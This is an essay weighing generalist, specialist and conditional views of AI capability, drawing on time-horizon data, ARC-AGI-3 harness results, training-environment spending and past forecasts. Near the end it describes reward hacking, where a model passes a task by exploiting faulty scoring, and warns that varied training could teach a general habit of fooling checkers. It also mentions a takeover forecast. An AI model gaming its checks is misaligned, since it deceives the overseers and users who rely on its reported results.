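METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares time horizons across nine benchmarks. In software, science questions and contest mathematics, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by sight or through web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months, but it isn't a language model, so we can learn little from it about unevenness within a single language model.

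AI models' time horizons have grown a great deal since 2025, but in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still describes AI abilities as jagged and expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Horizons differ between domains, which suggests that skill is specialised, but they grow at similar rates, as they would if skill were general. Both patterns would appear if each horizon were the product of a factor shared by all domains and a factor specific to that domain. Suppose a model can do 100-minute programming tasks and two-minute computer-use tasks, and both horizons double every four months. After two years they will be 6,400 minutes and 128 minutes. The programming horizon will still be 50 times longer, but the computer-use horizon will have passed the 100 minutes at which programming started. METR similarly estimated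 that computer use was about two years behind.

However, the growth rates weren't very similar. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every six months grows 16-fold, while one that doubles every two months grows 4,096-fold. Growth could also come from companies spending more on training in every domain, even if the domains share no skill.

The measurements are rough, too. For several benchmarks METR had only overall scores, so it had to assume that β was 0.6, and for many it had to estimate how long people take. In some domains the length of a task hardly affects a model's success. On one set of questions about videos, models did almost as well with long videos as with short ones. Length clearly matters on *OSWorld 2.0*, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks under 45 minutes and none of those over 163 minutes. But some short tasks were also difficult, and XLANG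 Lab concluded from this that trends from software apply only partly to general computer use.

### Unfamiliar games

A company could train a model for any of these domains. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize organisation, is a better test of what a model does in an environment it hasn't met before. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions a model uses compared with people, who can solve all the games.

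When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every model scored below 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% when ARC Prize changed the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its moves.

ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it decides to write. The alternative, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, a feature known as compaction. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort:

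| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the adapter can have had little private reasoning to preserve, so its benefit presumably came mostly from a better record of the game.

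The adapter contains no information about the rules or goals of any game, so the ability to work them out must come from the model, which needs a memory to use that ability fully. By contrast, the strategy that OpenAI's engineers once wrote for programming contests made up for a skill the model lacked.

Better memory explains only part of GPT-6 Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra was also much better at the games. When OpenAI tested Sol on the public games with the same two features in July 2026, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). That was below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester and far below Astra's later score, though Astra was tested on different games. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that the official harness understated its model.

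ARC Prize still thinks that a system with general intelligence should succeed in the standard harness, just as a good detective with a poor memory would know what to write in a notebook. That is a fair reason to report both scores. But the higher score is more relevant to what a deployed system could do, because OpenAI uses these memory features in its own products.

GPT-6 Astra's notes show that it turned each game into a compact set of symbols for objects, positions and planned moves. When another harness let it run code, it wrote separate programs for a maze game to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Together, these programs formed a world model of a game nobody had explained to it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about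 half as many on average.

This is some of the best evidence so far for the generalist view, particularly if general skill means learning faster, because the number of actions measures how much experience the model needed. But the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, as ARC Prize acknowledges. A company could also train a model on the 25 public games or on thousands of imitations.

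### Four explanations

Several explanations of jaggedness are plausible, and they make different predictions about how models will improve.

| Explanation | What weak domains lack | What should happen as models improve |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven training | Practice on tasks that a computer can check | Domains improve one at a time, as companies build training for them |
| Weak generalisation | A better way of learning | New domains keep needing a great deal of practice until someone changes the learning method |
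| Missing faculties | Memory, good vision or quick reactions | One new faculty improves every domain that needs it |
| Missing knowledge | Facts and conventions of the field | Manuals or expert examples improve one field and leave the others much as they were |

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, is a well-known proponent of the first explanation. He argues that models improve quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and lag on tasks that depend on context and common sense. METR likewise notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to improve models' performance on them with reinforcement learning. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that scores on OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks, such as planning meals, rose from 49.3% for GPT-5.2 to 80% for GPT-6 Astra in about nine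 months. It adds that AI companies use such tests to train their models.

However, software can also check most of *OSWorld 2.0*, where models remain much weaker than in mathematics. Cost may be part of the reason. One attempt at a task cost about $72 with Claude Opus 4.8, so 10,000 attempts would cost about $720,000. The model also learns little from a long attempt if it gets a score only at the end.

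Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, thinks uneven training is only part of the problem. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with a student who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first. He suspects that companies draw on public tests when they design training tasks, and that high scores therefore don't carry over to ordinary work.

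Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in seeing and moving, but not in mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped. He infers that people have a better way of learning than the models do. He suggests that part of it is an inner sense of how well things are going, which lets a teenager notice her own mistakes and learn to drive in about ten hours.

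GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 seems to conflict with Sutskever's view, because the model needed less experience of new games than people did. He could reply that a model with enough practice at puzzle games is still like the first student. Deciding between these accounts would require knowing how much practice the model had at such games.

There is good evidence that missing faculties limit models' performance. The Provider Adapter supplied a better memory, and scores rose at every level of reasoning. Laurente-Ticong describes a similar result with GPT-6 Astra, which controlled real robot arms and succeeded in standing three bottles upright in five of ten attempts. With new software that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four.

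But better memory wouldn't obviously have helped the research agents spend their budget, since they could check the balance at any time. Missing knowledge doesn't explain that failure either, though it may explain others. On *OSWorld 2.0*, agents that had to rebuild a metal bracket from an engineering drawing read the dimensions but produced a plausible-looking part with the wrong geometry. They might not have known the design software well enough, or they might have been poor at interpreting images.

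### Skill multiplied by knowledge

A model can be strong in some domains and weak in others even if its skill at steering outcomes is general. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's score in any domain is its steering skill multiplied by its knowledge of the domain, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If its steering skill is 0.9 everywhere, but its knowledge is 0.9 in mathematics and 0.3 in expenses systems, it scores 0.81 in mathematics and only a third of that, 0.27, in expenses systems.

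One could explain almost any set of scores this way by choosing suitable values for knowledge, so changes over time are a better test. If knowledge stays the same and skill rises from 0.6 to 0.9, both scores should rise by half, mathematics from 0.54 to 0.81 and expenses from 0.18 to 0.27.

Now suppose that mathematics rises by that much while expenses stays at 0.18. If the model's skill rose to 0.9, its knowledge of expenses systems must have fallen from 0.3 to 0.2, which is unlikely. If its skill stayed at 0.6, its knowledge of mathematics must have risen to 1.35, which is above the maximum. A shared skill can't explain the change. If models kept making large gains in one domain and none in others, without losing knowledge, that would be strong evidence against a shared skill.

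OpenAI's recent models don't show that pattern, but their scores don't rise in step either:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | *OSWorld 2.0*, partial score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 65.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 72.6% |

Both scores rose each time. Between the last two models, though, the ARC-AGI-3 score became eight times as high while the other rose by about a tenth. A change in shared skill alone, with everything else fixed, would have raised both by the same proportion. The difference could come from better note-taking or from practice at games. It could also come from the scoring, because ARC Prize found that once the best models understand a game, they usually play it about as efficiently as people, so a modest improvement in understanding may raise the score a lot. (The *OSWorld 2.0* figures for the two newer models come from a subset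 of the tasks.)

Researchers could test the idea more directly by changing a model's knowledge without changing its weights. In the illustration, a manual that raised the model's knowledge of expenses systems from 0.3 to 0.9 should raise its score from 0.27 to 0.81. If the model had a good memory and clear vision but its score still hardly moved, it would be hard to argue that it had a shared skill of 0.9.

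The expenses task in *OSWorld 2.0* came with a guide to the claims system. Agents read the rules and checked the bank charges, but still submitted claims with wrong or missing details. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also failed, even though they understood their research questions and could run the experiments. Someone who thinks the skill is general could reply that these agents lacked knowledge of the field, since that includes knowing what makes research publishable. That reply could excuse every failure unless researchers measured how much a model knows about a field before testing what it can get done there.

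## What does each view predict for trained AI, and how have the predictions fared?

Someone can always keep a theory by attributing every failure to missing knowledge or every success to hidden practice. Writing down predictions beforehand makes this harder. The three views give different answers to five questions about trained AI, though on each question two of them agree in some cases.

| Question | Generalist | Specialist | Conditional | Where two views agree |
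|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can a system trained in one domain do outside it? | A great deal, once it is skilled enough | Little, unless the tasks share particular knowledge | Little after narrow training, much more after varied training | Specialist and conditional, after narrow training |
| Do new domains need their own training? | Hardly any, beyond facts about the domain | Yes, about as much for each as for the last | Yes at first, then less as variety grows | Specialist and conditional, for the first few domains |
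| Do general models displace specialised ones? | Yes, in open-ended work | Not where someone pays for a good specialised one | Yes, if their training is varied enough | Generalist and conditional, after varied training |
| Does planning over hours extend to weeks? | Yes, apart from the build-up of small errors | No, long projects need their own practice | Only if training covers tasks of many lengths | Specialist and conditional, if all training tasks are short |
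| Do gaps between domains close as models improve? | Yes, even in domains with no training | Only where companies pay for training | Yes, as training becomes more varied | Generalist and conditional, after varied training |

The leading models learn from text on nearly every subject and then practise many kinds of task. A generalist and a defender of the conditional view expect nearly the same results from such models, so those results do little to decide between the two views. Only narrow training would separate the views, and companies have little commercial reason to train a leading model narrowly.

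### Yudkowsky on bigger language models

In his 2021 debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky suspected that "Stack More Layers" alone, meaning larger versions of GPT-3 trained in the same way, would not lead to a GPT-6 with true artificial general intelligence (AGI). One reason was that GPT-3's training had not given it deep enough ways of solving problems. Another was that GPT-3, unlike DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, had no setting that would make it search harder. He expected the first dangerous system to have such a setting.

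Since OpenAI's o1, developers have supplemented pretraining with reinforcement learning that makes models reason at length. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* attributes all the improvement between releases that share a base model, such as Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, to training after pretraining. Yudkowsky was right to expect additions to pretraining, but his forecast was about what would happen without them. That forecast remains untested because no leading developer now relies on pretraining alone.

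"True AGI" is also too vague to score. In January 2026, Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* reported that many top researchers thought models like ChatGPT and Claude had hit a dead end, while the leading companies disagreed. GPT-6 Astra, released eight months later, plays unfamiliar games well but still makes mistakes in office work, so either side can cite it as evidence.

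Yudkowsky's other forecast was that a system that became sufficiently superhuman at one task would very likely generalise to taking over the world. The cross-domain experiments on small models showed nothing like this, since most of the gains were in related domains or in abilities the models already had. But these experiments hardly test the forecast. Yudkowsky told Ngo that a general AI with the intelligence of a "village idiot", trained only in domains like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He worried more about one at Einstein's level. The small models are far below that level, and the models that are good at research mathematics have also trained on much else. He also never said how superhuman "sufficiently superhuman" is, so a defender can always say that no system has reached that point yet.

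Yudkowsky did claim one success. He had argued to Hanson that systems with complex architectures should generalise across domains, and GPT-3 then generalised more than that with a simpler design. He said, "Reality was far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer". Yet he also described GPT-3 as a mass of memorised shallow patterns. If shallow patterns can produce that much breadth, breadth is poor evidence that a model has learned a deep, shared skill. When he and Ngo returned to this point in a later session, he accepted GPT-3's abilities as some evidence for a rival view, which he associated with Dario Amodei, a founder of Anthropic.

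### Ngo's forgetful agent

Ngo imagined an agent that was trained on short experiments and lost track of a month-long one. Yudkowsky suggested that engineers could create such a limit deliberately by restricting how much a system can attend to at once. Ngo expected it to appear on its own too if developers trained agents only in environments where a long attention span brought no benefit.

Developers seem to have come close to those conditions. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, the head of the training-data company Mercor, says that agents mostly don't train on tasks of more than ten hours. He thinks companies now need tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. (Mercor sells such tasks, and he mentions that a few already take people up to a month.)

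Kirgis and colleagues' agents partly fit Ngo's description, because they soon dropped their most ambitious aims in six-day research projects. But they didn't forget what they were doing, since they finished and wrote up both projects. Poor scientific judgement would explain much of what went wrong. Also, six days of an agent's time isn't directly comparable to ten hours of a person's.

Ngo's claim would also be hard to disprove, because he described a possible agent without giving a probability and didn't define losing coherence. If an agent trained on ten-hour tasks managed a 100-hour project, that would only match the tenfold extension he found unsurprising. Even a 1,000-hour project, about six months of a person's work, would be only a mild surprise.

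### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that companies could meet customers' demands, such as caring for a patient or designing a spacecraft, with many bounded services, because no single service needs every competence. Some of these services would share tasks, such as applying the laws of physics, and others would need their own skills. He concluded that a single self-improving agent with all these abilities offered "no compelling value".

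Drexler thought that fitting general abilities into one agent would make development harder for little reward, and he wrongly expected specialised systems to provide services that a single language model can provide. In 2023 he acknowledged this error and said that language models had weakened his argument from complexity considerably, though not decisively.

He also expected the systems that customers use to be separate from the process that develops them. This prediction has held up better, since a deployed language model generally keeps fixed weights while its developer trains the next one.

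The broader forecast is very hard to refute. Drexler wrote that AGI would probably arrive "unless actively prevented", and that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. He also said that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" meant effectively the same as "general". One defender of his model later said it predicts poor returns on a system that does every task, but not on general building blocks. On that reading, Drexler predicted language models that companies adapt to hundreds of jobs, though on a plainer reading he thought nobody would need them.

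### General models with specialised training

Language models have replaced many separately built text programs. A company that wants an AI lawyer can start from a general model, which already reads English and knows some law, and train it further. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, expects every job to need its own agents and recommends that companies make them by training open-weight models.

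At the Sequoia event he gave the example of GLM 4.7, an open model that Mercor trained on 1,800 professional tasks using about $500,000 of computing power. Each task came with realistic emails and files, and a list of criteria for marking the answer. The model's score in corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. The model also improved on two other tests of professional work, and slightly on some further benchmarks.

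A specialist can point out that a capable general model scored under 5% until it was trained on this kind of work. A defender of the conditional view can point to the gains on other tests, although the clearest ones were in work much like the training. The before-and-after comparison is weak evidence about displacement, because it doesn't show whether the specialised model beats the best general one. The figures also come from a company that sells such training. Displacement is also hard to interpret because companies often train their own models to save money, so a small model can win customers by drafting leases at a lower price, even if a large one drafts them better.

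For now, most of the specialised training goes into general models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Mercor earned $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build such models. Mercor expects AI start-ups and large ordinary companies to bring in more revenue than those developers by 2028. If they do, and if they are buying better performance rather than lower costs, that would favour the specialist.

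The general models may also be becoming less alike. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, quotes Chetan Rane of Scale AI, another training-data company, who saw more divergence between models than a year earlier, with some developers concentrating on programming and others on business or consumer uses. Rane said that reinforcement learning generalises to some extent but has "fundamental limitations".

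### What developers spend on environments

A training environment is a copy of a program or workplace where a model can practise tasks and get a score. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI's newsletter. The first environments were for mathematics and programming, and demand is now growing for office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each. Developers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use.

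Estimates of total spending on environments differ widely. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on environments for programming and computer use, and expects this to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even if Anthropic was spending $90 million a year, fivefold growth would bring that to only $450 million. The second estimate covers fewer kinds of work, and Anthropic may not spend as much as it discussed.

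Foody's figures need similar caution. He told Sequoia Capital that some leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month, and gave $2,000 as an example price. At that price, one such customer would pay $100 million a month, about as much as Mercor's average monthly revenue from all its customers in the first half of 2026. Either most tasks cost much less than that, or orders of that size are rare or recent.

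Computing power still costs far more. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026, nineteen times the budget Anthropic discussed. Some of that computing power goes into practising the tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that specialised training is a minor expense. By one estimate they cite, a developer uses about $2,400 of computing power on each task, more than most tasks cost to buy.

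The specialist view predicts this spending, because it holds that a model has to practise expense reports to get good at them. ChinaTalk describes the trade in much this way, with developers buying "countless environments" that are often specific to one domain. The conditional view also predicts the spending, because it holds that a developer needs many different environments to produce a skill that works outside them. The amount of spending therefore doesn't favour either view.

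The number of tasks that each *new* domain requires would be more informative. Suppose a model needs 2,000 tasks to perform well in its first domain. If the specialist is right, the fiftieth domain will also need about 2,000, and all fifty will need about 100,000. If each domain instead needs 5% fewer tasks than the one before, the fiftieth will need only about 160, and all fifty about 37,000. Total spending rises with every added domain in both cases. Developers could check which pattern holds for their models, but they keep such details private.

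The spending is harder for a strict generalist to explain, because they would expect a model that is excellent at mathematics to need little practice at office work. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. The remark is informal and comes from someone who sells environments, but it agrees with some of the experiments on small models.

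### Would enough variety produce a general skill?

The argument for variety is that training a model in enough different environments should mostly strengthen habits that work in many of them, and those habits should then help in environments it hasn't trained in. Suppose a model practises equally in 1,000 environments. A shortcut that works only in one copy of a spreadsheet program helps in 0.1% of its practice. A habit of checking results before submitting them might help in half the environments, so training has 500 times as many chances to strengthen it.

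Some developers choose tasks with this in mind. A researcher told Barber and Denain that good training tasks should resemble one another and draw on common skills. They also quote Karpathy, who thinks models develop something that looks like reasoning by practising checkable tasks in many environments.

However, a network with billions of weights can hold both the shortcut and the habit, and the shortcut may work better where it applies. Training on Cheng and colleagues' six domains gave no consistent advantage outside them, though six is far fewer than the thousands of environments large developers can buy.

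A thousand training environments can also all leave out the same skills. Foody says that most people estimate that 60% or 70% of their work involves others, and guesses that only about 1% of tests measure how well models deal with people. If training tasks have the same gap, a model could practise in every office program and still be a poor negotiator. Similarly, ten thousand hour-long tasks give a model no practice at keeping a project going for a month.

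The environments may also have something in common that the developer didn't want. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. In a programming environment, for example, it may find a later version of the code that already contains the fix. If many environments have faulty scoring, a habit of looking for the fault will raise the model's score in all of them. Varied training could then produce a general skill at steering, but one aimed at fooling whoever checks the work.

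### Experiments that would separate the views

Four experiments could test these views better than market data can. Each would need a domain that can't have appeared in the model's pretraining data. Researchers could invent one, such as running a fictional port with its own software, customs rules and quarrelsome shipping agents.

The first experiment would vary the number of training domains. Copies of one pretrained model would practise the same total number of tasks, drawn from one, ten, 100 or 1,000 domains. Another copy would get no practice. The researchers would measure how well each copy ran the port at first, and how many practice tasks it needed to reach a set standard.

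The second would vary the length of tasks. One copy would practise only ten-hour tasks, and another tasks of every length from minutes to ten hours. Both would then attempt 100-hour tasks, with good memory tools so that poor memory couldn't explain a failure. If a copy completed 95% of ten-hour tasks and its errors were independent, it should complete 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the 100-hour tasks. A much lower figure would mean that long projects require something the copy doesn't learn from ten-hour tasks.

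For the third, researchers would pretrain a model on a restricted set of texts, train it on mathematics alone, and test it on the port as it got better at mathematics. For the fourth, they would find the parts of a network that matter most for planning in programming, switch them off, and see whether planning got worse in unrelated domains too. They would do this with one copy trained narrowly and another trained on many domains.

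| Experiment | Generalist expects | Specialist expects | Conditional view |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training domains | Every copy that becomes highly skilled runs the port well | Extra domains help only if they share particular skills with running a port | Copies with more domains start better and learn faster |
| Longer tasks | Both copies complete about 60% | Both complete far fewer | Only the copy with mixed lengths comes close to 60% |
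| Mathematics alone | Port scores start to climb once the mathematics is good enough | Port scores stay low | Port scores stay low |
| Switching off planning in programming | Planning gets worse everywhere in both copies | Planning gets worse only in programming and closely related work | Planning gets worse everywhere in the varied copy, but mainly in programming in the narrow one |

The mathematics experiment can't distinguish the specialist view from the conditional one, but it is the most direct test of Yudkowsky's forecast. A flat result would count against him only if he or another generalist had said beforehand how good at mathematics the model must be before its port scores should rise. If they set that level very high, the test would be dangerous by his own account, because researchers would have to build the kind of system he warns about to run it.
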